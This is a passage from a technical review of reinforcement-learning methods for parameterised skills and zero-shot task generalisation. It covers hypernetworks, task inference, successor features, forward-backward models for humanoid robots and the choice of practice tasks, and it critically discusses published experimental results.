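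They suggest that the hypernetwork has an advantage because it generalises over whole policies, while the rival generalises over single actions. The experiment supports the advantage but doesn't isolate this cause, and it doesn't test tasks far from those used in training. The cheetah's desired speeds ran from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.5, leaving out zero, so a random split usually puts training speeds right next to a held-out one. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks with a task description as input generally rely on interpolation to generalise, and the same caution seems reasonable for a hypernetwork.

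The method also needed a lot of data. The cheetah had 34 training speeds and 6 test speeds, and practice on the training speeds alone took 34 million steps. The method assumes a nearly optimal policy for each training task, although it still worked when some agents had not fully converged.

### Written skills as model weights

A recent successor to this design takes its task description in ordinary language. In *Parametric Skills*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork that takes a written skill as input, such as a procedure for a coding job, and outputs a small adjustment to a language model's weights. The model can then use the skill without having the text in its prompt. This has the form of a parameterised skill, but the hypernetwork is not trained by reinforcement learning. It first learns to make the model reproduce the text of a skill, and then recorded examples of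 skills in use. Each stage trains on predicting the next token, or piece of text, rather than on maximising a reward. The closest thing to trial and error is an additional loop in which a verifier checks the model's solution and the system revises the written skill if the solution is rejected. The tests do involve acting over many steps, in simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and software-agent tasks (SkillEval).

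These tests also compare the two designs, because a skill in the prompt is a task description given as input. Zhao and colleagues used models with 4, 8 and 9 billion parameters. The ALFWorld figures below are success rates in per cent, and the SkillEval figures are average scores over four runs.

| | ALFWorld, 4B | ALFWorld, 8B | ALFWorld, 9B | SkillEval, 4B | SkillEval, 8B | SkillEval, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
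| Weights generated from the skill | 90.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 57.8 | 48.9 | 63.1 |
| Skill text in the prompt | 24.5 | 75.9 | 63.5 | 57.8 | 42.5 | 61.0 |
| No skill | 26.6 | 56.6 | 57.3 | 58.6 | 43.6 | 60.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.1 | 91.2 | 94.5 | 61.4 | 53.0 | 62.0 |

On ALFWorld, the generated weights beat ordinary fine-tuning by 8 points for the smallest model, 2 for the middle one and less than 1 for the largest. Their lead over prompting was much larger, but fine-tuning is a better comparison because the hypernetwork had trained on examples of skills in use, while the prompted models had no such extra training. On SkillEval, fine-tuning did better than the generated weights for two of the three models, and for the smallest model no method of supplying the skill did better than leaving it out.

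Some of the training examples came from the work that introduced SkillEval, so the test tasks may resemble the training tasks. The results show that generating weights from a written skill is feasible, but they are much weaker evidence that this approach generalises better than a network trained just as thoroughly with the description as input.

### New combinations of familiar words

Speeds and target positions have an obvious order, so a new value usually lies between two old ones, but words have no such order. An agent that has practised visiting sheep, visiting pigs and picking up pigs has encountered every word in "pick up sheep", but this doesn't guarantee that its network will combine them correctly. Robots that follow instructions face this problem with a far larger vocabulary.

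Oh, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied how one network can cover a family of tasks in a three-dimensional world based on the game Minecraft. Each task paired one of three verbs (visit, pick up, transform) with one of six objects, and the agent trained on 12 of the 18 pairs. The network turned each pair g into a list of numbers, φ(g), and used it to compute the weights of some of its layers. This design lies between giving the network the task as an extra input and using a full hypernetwork.

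To make the words combine, the researchers added an analogy objective. If verbs and objects are independent, the difference between "visit" and "pick up" should be the same for every object. In terms of the network's numbers,

φ(pick up, sheep) − φ(visit, sheep) ≈ φ(pick up, pig) − φ(visit, pig).

The agent has practised three of these four tasks, so the equation fixes roughly where the fourth should lie. The training objective penalises the squared difference between the equation's two sides. Giving every task the same numbers would satisfy the equation, so the objective also penalises different tasks that are too close together and non-analogous pairs that have similar differences.

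Without the analogy objective, the agent succeeded in 99.8 per cent of episodes on practised pairs but only 34.8 per cent on unseen ones, even though it knew all the individual words. A test on practised pairs alone would not have revealed this gap. With the objective, the success rate on unseen pairs rose to 99.5 per cent. In a simpler two-dimensional grid world, it rose from 49.6 to 99.6 per cent.

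The same approach also helped the agent generalise to new numbers of repetitions. The agent practised doing something one, three or five times and then had to do it two, four, six or seven times. Analogies based on arithmetic raised its success rate from 24.9 to 94.5 per cent. The main difficulty was knowing when to stop, since the agent had already practised every combination of verb and object.

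Much of this generalisation comes from the researchers' knowledge of the tasks. They specified which analogies hold, and the objective could include the names of unseen pairs, although the agent never practised them. This is clearest in a variant with the verb "interact with", which means "pick up" for some objects and "transform" for others. Success on unseen objects rose from 2.2 to 99.7 per cent, but only because the researchers had drawn analogies within the correct groups. If they had put an object in the wrong group, the same objective would have taught the wrong behaviour. Because the 99.5 per cent depends on the analogies being true, the 34.8 per cent is the better guide to what this network could learn from practice alone.

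Oh and colleagues then trained a controller to follow a list of instructions by choosing tasks for the skill. They trained it on lists of four instructions and tested it on lists of 20, in which some instructions required repeating an action two or three times. It completed 75 per cent of the long lists when the instructions were familiar and 56 per cent when they were new. If the skill failed independently in 0.5 per cent of its executions, it would complete even 60 executions in a row about 74 per cent of the time. So some of the failures on new instructions probably came from the controller, or from conditions that made the skill less reliable than in its own test.

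## What if the agent is not told which task it faces?

The methods so far need the task parameters, τ, as an input, but sometimes nobody can supply them. For example, a walking robot may have to cross a bridge in a crosswind it can't measure. It can try the task and infer what it faces from what happens. Or a user may be able to score results but not describe the task in numbers. The user can then supply a reward function, and the agent can convert rewards into an input for its policy. The two approaches have different requirements at test time, which determine whether their results count as zero-shot.

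### Inferring the task from experience

Researchers call a family of tasks like the windy bridges a hidden-parameter MDP, because the agent never observes τ. It does observe the results of its actions. Let h be its history of states, actions and rewards on the task so far. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, use Bayes' rule to turn this history into a probability for each possible task:

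p(τ | h) ∝ p(τ) · p(s₀ | τ) · ∏ₜ p(rₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, τ).

Each factor in the product is the probability of the reward and next state observed at one time step if τ were the true task. Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be calm or windy, and a walker slips sideways on 20 per cent of steps in calm air and 80 per cent in wind. After two slips in a row, the probability of wind is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94 per cent.

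The formula doesn't contain the policy that chose the actions, so an agent can learn to make this inference from old data. If each task is an MDP, the agent can act optimally knowing only its current state and these probabilities. The exact calculation is usually infeasible, so Humplik and colleagues train a network to approximate it. They use the true task as a label during training. At test time the network needs no label, but it does need experience, so an agent that has just started may have to spend part of its attempt finding out what the task is.

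### A skill vector from a few trials

*Meta-Learning Parameterized Skills* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea to build parameterised skills without the labelled task parameters that da Silva and colleagues' method required. A context encoder network, φ, maps recorded experience, h, to a short vector, z = φ(h), which the policy π(a | s, z) takes as an extra input. For each skill, the agent trains the encoder and policy on 60 to 200 tasks of one kind. On a new task, it runs a few episodes, passes them to the encoder and then acts using the resulting z.

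No weights change at this stage, but the agent has still used trials on the new task. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) call a policy "few-shot" rather than zero-shot if it first has to collect a few episodes of new data, even in a simulator. By that definition the encoder method is few-shot. The difference matters in practice because a robot can fail while collecting that data, for example by falling off the bridge as it learns about the wind.

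Fu and colleagues also want z to work as a control that something else can adjust, so that a small change in z produces a small change in behaviour. Their training objective therefore includes a smoothness term, which takes trajectories h₁ and h₂ from two tasks and penalises

( ‖φ(h₁) − φ(h₂)‖ − κ · DTW(h₁, h₂) )².

The first part is the distance between the two skill vectors. Dynamic time warping (DTW) measures the distance between the trajectories after stretching or compressing them in time to line them up, and κ sets the scale. For example, suppose one walker's positions are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and another's are 0, 1, 2, 3, 3. Their positions differ by a total of 3 when compared moment by moment, but their DTW distance is 0 because they follow the same path and one sets off later.

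Comparing trajectories only helps if they reveal what differs between tasks. A walker that copes well with a crosswind may follow the same line across the bridge whatever the wind, so the wind speed would be hard to infer from its position. That may be why the encoder received the walker's full state for the bridge task, but only its position for tasks with doorways and coins. In the main version of the method, the smoothness term compares only successful trajectories, so it has no effect until the agent has solved every training task at least once. A second version, which compares any two trajectories, learned more slowly on the doorway task but reached a similar final performance. Fu and colleagues say they don't know whether dynamic time warping would work when the observations are images.

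### Using the skills as actions

Once the skills are fixed, the system has three levels. The top level chooses a skill, such as "pass a doorway", and the middle level chooses its vector z. The skill's policy then controls the joints for a set number of steps. The top two levels use the skills as parameterised actions.

The middle level chooses z directly, without the encoder, so it could choose a vector unlike any used in the skill's training. When Fu and colleagues plotted the encoder's vectors for the training tasks, they found most of them in one cluster, with a few distant outliers and empty space between. A policy may do anything when given a vector from that empty space, so they limited each entry of z to a central range containing at least 90 per cent of its observed values.

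The limits may exclude some real but extreme tasks. In the robot-arm tasks, z has four entries, so cutting 10 per cent of the values from each could exclude up to 40 per cent of the observed vectors. The box may also include a good deal of empty space. The doorway skill has a two-dimensional z but only one hidden number, the door's position. If its vectors lie along a curve, a box around them will include large areas where there are no vectors.

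The main test was a simulated obstacle course with 10 or 15 barriers for a four-legged robot called the "ant". At each barrier, the ant had to find a doorway, cross a bridge in wind of unknown speed, collect coins on the way to a goal, or push a box aside. It received a reward only for passing a barrier or finishing the course. Completing 15 barriers took around 5,000 time steps, but the upper levels made only 15 decisions. The trained agent passed all the barriers on both courses, while three other methods for learning skills or hierarchies passed at most two. Those methods were rewarded more often but had not practised each type of barrier separately beforehand, so the comparison mainly shows the value of that practice.

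In a second test, the agent also learned to make coffee with a simulated robot arm, which pushed a mug under the machine, pressed the button, returned to its starting position, reached for the mug and pulled it to a target. But in both tests the researchers used the same order of subtasks and the same hidden parameters throughout training and evaluation. On the obstacle course, the upper levels also received the number of barriers the ant had passed as input, so they could learn by trial and error which z suited the seventh barrier. The results therefore show that an agent with these skills can learn a long course efficiently by practising on it, but not that it could complete a new course without practice.

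The experiments without the smoothness term are more informative about reliability. Skills trained without it did somewhat worse on the individual ant tasks, but much worse when the upper levels had to use them in a sequence. In a separate test, the arm had to push and pull a mug repeatedly to different places. Fu and colleagues picked versions of the push and pull skills that had similar success rates on their own but differed in smoothness, and performance on the long task fell quickly as smoothness got worse. This is probably because when neighbouring vectors produce unrelated behaviour, trying one gives the agent little information about the rest. The skills may have differed in other ways as well, since the least smooth ones came from a different training method, and the main results average only three training runs. Still, a skill's success rate when tested alone was a poor guide to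 its usefulness to a planner.

### What a chain does to reliability

On the obstacle course, the agent had only as many decisions as there were barriers, so every skill had to work the first time. If each skill succeeds 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, an agent completes 10 in a row about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰) and 15 in a row about 46 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁵). To complete 15 in a row in 95 per cent of attempts, each skill would have to succeed about 99.7 per cent of the time.

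Chains of skills with the same 95 per cent average can succeed at different rates. If nine skills never fail and the tenth fails half the time, the average is 95 per cent, but a chain of all ten succeeds only 50 per cent of the time. Shared causes of failure can instead raise a chain's success rate. Suppose a robot's sensors are well calibrated on half of all days, and its skills never fail on those days but succeed 90 per cent of the time on the others. The average is again 95 per cent, but the robot completes 15 skills in a row about 60 per cent of the time, because its failures fall on the same days.

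We can calculate the chance that a sequence of skills succeeds without assuming that their successes are independent. To do this, we multiply the success rates of the skills, each measured from the situations the previous skills leave when they succeed. These rates may be lower than those measured by testing each skill from a tidy starting position.

Retries can make skills much more reliable. If the agent notices each failure, can return to where it was and may try once more, a skill's success rate rises from 95 to 99.75 per cent, and a chain of 15 succeeds about 96 per cent of the time. But this assumes that the second attempt fails independently of the first. An agent that has inferred the wrong wind speed and keeps the same z will probably fail again in the same way.

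### When the task is a reward function

For the second approach, the environment stays the same and only the reward changes. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features,

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w,

where φ now stands for a list of measurable features of what happened and the weights w say how much each one is worth. The value of a policy π then splits in the same way:

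Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w.

The entries of ψ are the successor features, the discounted amounts of each feature that the agent expects to collect if it takes action a and then follows π. They depend on the policy and the environment but not on w.

One of the paper's examples is a producer whose goods change in price. Suppose one policy produces 10 chairs and 2 tables, and another produces 4 chairs and 5 tables. When both goods sell for 1, the first policy is worth 12 and the second 9. When the price of a table rises to 3, they are worth 16 and 19, and the agent can tell, without running either again, that the second is now better. It can also combine stored policies by computing each action's value under every policy and taking the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well the combined policy performs.

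A library of stored policies contains a limited number of behaviours. Universal successor features replace the library with one network, ψ(s, a, z), and a continuous family of policies π_z, each trained for the reward with weights z. For a new task, someone labels a sample of states with rewards, and linear regression finds the z whose weighted features best match those rewards, as *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) describes. The agent then runs π_z without trying the task first.

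But successor features need a reward that can be written as a weighted sum of the features. If the features are a robot's x and y coordinates, a weighted sum can reward going as far east as possible, but not stopping in the middle of the room. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) compared many ways of choosing features and found only one that made successor features work reliably. Another method, which learns its own representation, did best overall.

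### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced this method. It starts from the successor measure, M(s′ | s, a), which is the discounted amount of time that an agent will spend in each state s′ after taking action a in state s and then following its policy. The value of the action is this time multiplied by the reward in each state, added up over all states. The method approximates M for every policy π_z with two networks:

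M(s′ | s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′),

where ρ is the distribution of states in the training data. The forward network, F, summarises where the agent will go, and the backward network, B, summarises how an agent can get to s′, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Multiplying by the reward and adding up gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · E[B(s′) r(s′)],

with the expectation taken over ρ. The reward now appears only in the second factor, and the agent can estimate that factor from n states with known rewards:

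z = (1/n) Σᵢ r(sᵢ) B(sᵢ).

Training uses no task rewards. The algorithm draws many vectors z, trains each policy π_z to choose actions that make F(s, a, z) · z large, and fits F and B to the states those policies reach. When a user later supplies a reward, the formula gives z, and the network already contains a policy for that z. If the task is to reach a particular state, z is B of that state.

Touati and Ollivier prove that the resulting policies are optimal for any reward if training is perfect, which it isn't in practice. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) points out that the result also needs vectors of unlimited length and training data that cover every state. With shorter vectors and patchy data, the policies tend to collapse into a few behaviours that do badly on the tasks people care about. The policy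 ignores any part of a reward function that has no correlation with any entry of B, because that part adds nothing to z. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a variant of the method that fits F and B to the behaviour recorded in a dataset before deriving new policies from F.

At test time the agent needs rewards for a sample of states. If the reward function is available as code, the agent can run it on states stored during training, so it needs no trials on the new task and the result is zero-shot. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) explicitly assumes that the user specifies the reward function fully. If the agent can find out the reward only by visiting states on the new task, it needs trials.

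The value of z also depends on which states are sampled. If a task rewards only 1 per cent of states, a random sample of 100 will contain no rewarded states about 37 per cent of the time. In that case z is zero and gives no information about the task.

### Humanoid robots

Researchers call such models behaviour foundation models because one trained network can carry out many tasks on request. *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025) notes that the name also covers models trained in other ways, such as those that learn to follow partly masked descriptions of a motion.

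Tirinzoni and colleagues trained Meta Motivo, a forward-backward model for a simulated humanoid. To keep its policies close to useful human behaviour, they added a term that rewards resemblance to 8,902 recorded human motions. They tested it on 45 reward functions, 50 hand-picked poses and 990 held-out motions. The table compares two sizes of the model with algorithms trained separately on each task.

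| | Model with 25 million parameters | Model with 288 million parameters | Separate training for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on the reward functions | 152 | 180 | 250 |
| Poses reached | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| Held-out motions followed to the end | 83% | 84% | 94% |

The smaller model earned on average 61 per cent of the return of agents trained separately for each task, but human judges who watched clips of both found that they completed the reward tasks about equally often. The judges also considered Meta Motivo's movements more natural in 83 per cent of cases. The pose results show a clearer weakness, because even the larger model missed about one pose in three. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the model struggles with tasks far from the recorded motions, such as moving along the ground.

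The BFM-Zero project applied the method to a physical robot, the Unitree G1. Li and colleagues trained the policy in simulation with 40 long motion recordings, and varied the masses, friction and sensor noise to make it tolerate differences between the simulator and the robot. In simulation, this version scored about 26 per cent lower on reward tasks than an idealised version with full information and no such variation, but only about 2 per cent lower on following motions. On the physical robot, the same network followed dances, reached poses, performed tasks specified by simple reward functions and got up after someone pulled it to the ground. These demonstrations covered only a few selected tasks, so they don't give a success rate.

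The simulation tests also exposed a source of failure that doesn't exist when the user supplies τ. Each time Li and colleagues computed z for a reward function, they used a different random sample of stored states, so the same reward function could produce a different policy. The scores were fairly consistent for one reward function, but a few were very poor for another. A tester measuring the reliability of such a skill therefore has to repeat both the computation of z and the rollouts.

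A reward function also can't describe a change in the robot or its surroundings. When Li and colleagues fixed a 4-kilogram weight to the robot's torso and had it stand on one leg, the zero-shot vector led to a collision within 5 seconds. They then searched for a better z by trying candidates in a simulator, without changing the network weights, which counts as few-shot by their definition. With the new z, the robot kept its balance for more than 15 seconds.

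Another way to deal with changed dynamics is to add an encoder to a forward-backward model, as *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) does. The encoder, which is similar to the one in the first approach, reads long sequences of experience. If this experience has to come from the new environment, the agent needs some interaction there, even though the method is described as zero-shot.

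*P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the policy images from a depth camera so that it can detect the change, while z describes only the intended movement. The same vector for walking forward therefore produces high steps on stairs and a different gait on a slope, although all the recorded motions came from flat ground. In simulation, the researchers disturbed the robot while it was following 994 motions it had not trained on, over seven types of terrain. It returned to roughly the right heading and speed, and kept them, in 61.4 per cent of trials. Two earlier controllers did so in 16.6 and 0.5 per cent.

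Part of that lead probably arises because the policy also receives the target heading and speed as inputs, which are the two quantities the test measures. The recovery rate was 39.5 per cent without the heading input and 42.9 per cent without the speed input. The full model's recovery rate was also 20 points higher on the new motions than on the training motions, where it was 41.2 per cent. This negative generalisation gap is more likely due to a difference in difficulty between the two sets than to the robot being better at unfamiliar motions.

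## Which example tasks should be practised, and how many?

In the dart experiment, da Silva and colleagues drew the practice targets at random. Random selection is simple, but it gives easy tasks as much practice as hard ones. A footballer who already hits every target within 20 metres gains little from another short pass, or from attempting a shot that nobody could make. To choose well, an agent has to estimate how far practising one task would improve its performance on all the others.

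### Predicting the gain from practice

In 2014, Da Silva and colleagues turned this idea into a rule for choosing tasks. The agent picks a task, learns a policy for it, updates the skill, and measures how well the updated skill does on that task. It then adds the measurement to a model of the skill's performance and uses the model to pick the next task.

The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from a few measured values and quantifies the uncertainty of each estimate. Here the function is J(τ), the skill's performance on task τ. After the agent has practised t tasks, the model predicts a performance of μₜ(τ) with a standard deviation of σₜ(τ), even for tasks the agent has never tried.

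To judge a candidate task, the agent imagines that it has practised the task and reached an optimistic score, the top of the model's 95 per cent interval:

j(τ) = μₜ(τ) + 1.96 σₜ(τ).

It adds this imaginary score to the model, which changes the predictions for related tasks too. If μ̂ₜ₊₁ stands for the new predictions, the expected improvement in skill performance, or EISP, is

EISPₜ(τ) = ∫ P(τ′) [μ̂ₜ₊₁(τ′) − μₜ(τ′)] dτ′.

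A task's expected improvement in skill performance (EISP) is the predicted rise in performance across all tasks τ′ from practising that task, weighted by how often each τ′ occurs. The agent practises the task with the highest EISP.

Suppose there are five equally likely targets. Four stand close together, each with a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.8 with its neighbours. The fifth stands behind a ridge, with a standard deviation of 20 and no correlation with the rest. An optimistic score on the fifth target raises its own prediction by 39.2 points and no other, so the average over the five rises by 7.8. An optimistic score on one of the four raises its own prediction by 19.6 points and the other three by 15.7 each, so the average rises by 13.3. The agent therefore starts with the group, although the target behind the ridge is the one it knows least about. After that,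 a second target from the group would add only 4.4 points, and the target behind the ridge comes next. (These figures leave out measurement noise and the passage of time.)

Time matters because the skill improves as the agent practises. Suppose the skill scored 40 on a target early on and scores 80 there now. An ordinary Gaussian process treats both scores as noisy measurements of one fixed value and predicts about 60. Da Silva and colleagues corrected this by changing the kernel, the function that says how closely two measurements should agree. They multiplied an ordinary kernel k_S, which compares only the task parameters, by a factor that depends on when the agent took the measurements:

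k(τ₁, t₁; τ₂, t₂) = k_S(τ₁, τ₂) · [1 + (C − 1) exp(−(t₁ − t₂)² / ρ)].

For measurements taken at the same time, the factor equals C, which is larger than 1. It falls towards 1 as the time between measurements increases, at a rate set by ρ. Recent scores therefore influence the current prediction more than old ones.

### The catapult experiment

Da Silva and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated catapult on hilly terrain. The only task parameter was the horizontal distance to the target, so the agent had no information about height or slope. The skill returned a launch angle and speed. On rough ground, neighbouring targets could require quite different launches, so some stretches needed far more practice than others.

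The experiment compared five ways of picking the next target.

| Rule | Next target to practise |
|---|---|
| Uniform random | Any target, with equal probability |
| Task distribution | A target drawn from P |
| Lower confidence bound | The target with the lowest predicted performance |
| Expected improvement | The target whose own score should improve most |
| EISP | The target that should most improve average performance over P |

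The researchers averaged the results over 50 randomly generated terrains, once with all targets equally likely and once with targets near the middle more likely. In both cases EISP gave the best skill and expected improvement gave the worst.

Always practising the weakest target failed because some targets were too difficult, and the agent kept returning to them whether or not it was making progress. Expected improvement led the agent to refine launches that already worked, for marginal gains, and to neglect ranges of targets that it still missed. Both rules come from the problem of finding the single input with the best value, and neither takes account of what the agent learns about one task by practising another. Random practice is therefore a more demanding comparison for EISP than either rule.

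On one terrain, targets at the near end of the range were likely to occur, but EISP rarely picked them because a few solutions there generalised easily. It picked many targets in a difficult stretch at the far end, until the model predicted no further gain.

The experiment measured progress by the number of tasks practised rather than the number of launches. If hard targets take more launches to solve, a rule that selects them will look better on this measure than it would if the number of launches were fixed. The experiment also varied only one task parameter. With several parameters, a Gaussian process needs many more measurements to make useful predictions, so the agent may finish much of its practice before the model can guide its choice of tasks.

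### Choosing tasks from a modelled generalisation gap

*Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a later approach that predicts how quickly performance falls as tasks get further from the practised one. It trains a separate policy for each chosen task and, for every other task, uses whichever of these policies performs best. This gives a set of policies instead of one parameterised skill, but the problem of choosing tasks is much the same.

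They assume that a policy trained on task x loses performance in proportion to its distance from the new task x′, so the loss is m|x − x′| for some slope m. A Gaussian process predicts how well training on x itself will go. The next task is the one that maximises

a(x) = E[ max(0, μ(x) + √β σ(x) − m|x − x′| − best(x′)) ],

where the average runs over all tasks x′, best(x′) is the performance that the existing policies already reach on x′, and β sets how much weight uncertainty gets. The maximum with zero is there because a new policy that does worse on some task does no harm, since the old one is still available.

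For example, suppose the tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 10, every policy does equally well on its own task, and the agent has already trained a policy at 5. The weakest tasks are then at the two ends but, as with the catapult, they are not the best ones to practise. A second policy at 0 would help only with tasks on one side of it. The best place for it is about 1.7 (or 8.3), where it raises average performance by a third more than it would at 0.

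Cho and colleagues tested this on ten families of traffic-control tasks and twelve families of standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole of varying length. The table gives average performance after training 15 policies, scaled so that 1 is best. The ideal choice uses the results of every possible policy, which no real agent would have in advance.

| | Traffic | Standard control |
|---|---|---|
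| One policy for all tasks | 0.606 | 0.696 |
| A separate policy for every task | 0.678 | 0.809 |
| 15 policies, random tasks | 0.759 | 0.890 |
| 15 policies, tasks chosen by the model | 0.767 | 0.900 |
| 15 policies, ideal choice | 0.785 | 0.930 |

The method matched the first two rows with up to 43 times less training data, which is the paper's headline figure, but 15 policies trained on random tasks also beat both rows. Choosing the tasks carefully added only about 0.01, between a quarter and a third of the difference between random and ideal choice. With 15 policies spread along a single task parameter, even random tasks leave few large gaps, so careful selection could add little.

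Zhou, Cho and Wu (2026), in *Structure Detection for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to several task parameters. They split the performance of a policy trained on x and used on y into four parts,

J(π_x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + h(x, y) + C,

where f is the quality of the policy, g reflects the difficulty of the new task, h is the effect of the mismatch between the two tasks, and C is a constant. In some families, f hardly varies and h falls steadily with distance. Choosing tasks then becomes a clustering problem, in which the agent places its practice tasks so that the average task is as close as possible to one of them. The algorithm checks for this pattern after each round and otherwise falls back on the Gaussian process. On a combined score over pole balancing, walking, traffic and crop management, it did 12.49 per cent better than the best earlier method of this kind.

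Neither method decides how long to practise each task. *Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) addresses this by taking one policy trained on the whole family and fine-tuning several copies, each on a different region of the task space. During training, the method fits a curve to each copy's progress on every task and gives more training to the copies expected to bring the most new tasks above a set threshold. In a simulation of a four-legged robot under 1,000 combinations of gravity and friction, the original policy passed the threshold on 31.1 per cent of tasks. Four copies with equal shares of training reached 64.7 per cent, the best rival method of dividing the training reached 91.9 per cent, and the new method reached 99.5 per cent. On a pole-balancing family, the best rival and the new method were almost level, at 87.3 and 87.6 per cent.

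These percentages show how well the method covers a known set of tasks. The 1,000 tasks are not held out, because the method tests every copy on every task while dividing up the training, and again at the end to decide which copy to use for each task. Measuring performance on new tasks would require a fresh sample.

### Generating tasks at the edge of the agent's ability

A program can generate practice tasks as the agent improves, instead of choosing them from a list. In unsupervised environment design, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, a "teacher" program sets the parameters of each training environment, or level, such as the size of a maze, and the agent is its "student". *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) describes a common version with two teachers. One generates new levels, and the other stores levels that are difficult for the student and brings them back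 for more practice.

The teacher needs a score for each level. Difficulty alone won't do, because the hardest levels are the impossible ones. Dennis and colleagues used regret, which is zero on an impossible level. But nobody usually knows the best possible return, so the teacher has to estimate the regret. For tasks that end in success or failure, an alternative is learnability,

p(1 − p),

where p is the student's current success rate. It is 0.25 at a success rate of 50 per cent, 0.09 at 90 per cent, and zero for levels that the student always or never solves. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts this score, citing a 2024 result by Rutherford and colleagues that two widely used substitutes for regret were poorly correlated with learnability, and that selecting for learnability directly often worked better.

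Learnability can overrate a task when outcomes depend on chance. If gusts of wind prevent any policy from hitting a certain target more than half the time, a student that has mastered the shot still has p = 0.5, so the target keeps the highest possible score. The student's true regret would be zero, because no policy does better.

Recent work has tried to make these methods more reliable and efficient. Earlier guarantees described the student that would result if training converged, but didn't show that it would converge. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that provably converges when the teacher's gain is exactly the student's loss. It outperformed earlier methods in two of three test environments. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, Li,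 Tio and Varakantham (2026) give the teacher a summary of what the student can do, so that the teacher needs fewer rounds of trial and error to find useful levels.

A generated curriculum may also help simply because training begins with easy levels. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) raises this possibility for four-legged robots. To separate this effect from that of the adaptive teacher, an experiment needs a control group that starts on easy levels without the teacher.

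EISP weights every task by its probability, P, whereas a teacher that scores levels by regret or learnability alone ignores how often they occur in use. Such a teacher may spend much of the training on rare and awkward levels, which suits a user who wants acceptable performance everywhere better than one who wants a high average.

### How the gap closes as tasks are added

The clearest measurements of how many tasks an agent needs come from video games whose levels a program can generate without limit. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the end of the level. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply. Every agent practised for 256 million time steps, so only the number of different levels varied. The agents then attempted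 new levels from the same generator, without further learning. The researchers did the same with randomly generated mazes, in which the agent could see only the area around it.

An agent in these games sees the level on a screen and receives no task parameters, so it is not strictly a parameterised skill. But the experiment shows how performance on new tasks depends on the number of tasks practised. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

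| Training levels | CoinRun, practised levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, practised levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

After training on 100 levels, the CoinRun agent solved almost all of those levels but failed on a third of new ones. The generalisation gap, the difference in success rate between practised and new levels, fell from 33 percentage points to 13 with 1,000 training levels and to about 2 with 4,000. In the mazes, the gap was still 12 points with 16,000 training levels. So the number of examples that is enough for one family of tasks may be far too small for another, even when both look simple.

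The number of tasks needed also depends on the learner. The CoinRun figures in the table are for the larger of two networks. The smaller one solved 78 per cent of new levels after training on 4,000 levels and 88 per cent after training on 16,000. The larger network could reach 88 per cent with fewer than 2,000.

A third game shows that adding tasks can still help when the gap between practised and new tasks has almost closed. In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins, agents trained on 6,400 levels scored 11.7 on practised levels and 11.4 on new ones. With an unlimited supply of levels, both scores rose to about 16. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the mixture of easy and hard levels acts as a curriculum, and that with more levels the agent is more likely to learn something that helps it on the rest of its training set.

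*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment on the 16 games of Procgen, training agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. Larger networks again did better on new levels.

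These counts come from agents of 2018 and 2019 that learned each game from scratch, so they may not apply to current systems, which often start from a pretrained model. Robotics researchers have since measured similar curves for the number of real rooms and objects in the training data. Some newer work tries to use knowledge of how tasks vary to reduce the number needed. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montufar, 2025) assumes that an environment's dynamics and rewards change in a regular way with the task parameters, and builds this into the equation from which the agent learns its values. If the assumption is wrong, the agent may generalise confidently but wrongly, just as a wrong analogy would have misled the network of Oh and colleagues.

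### A bound on the number of tasks

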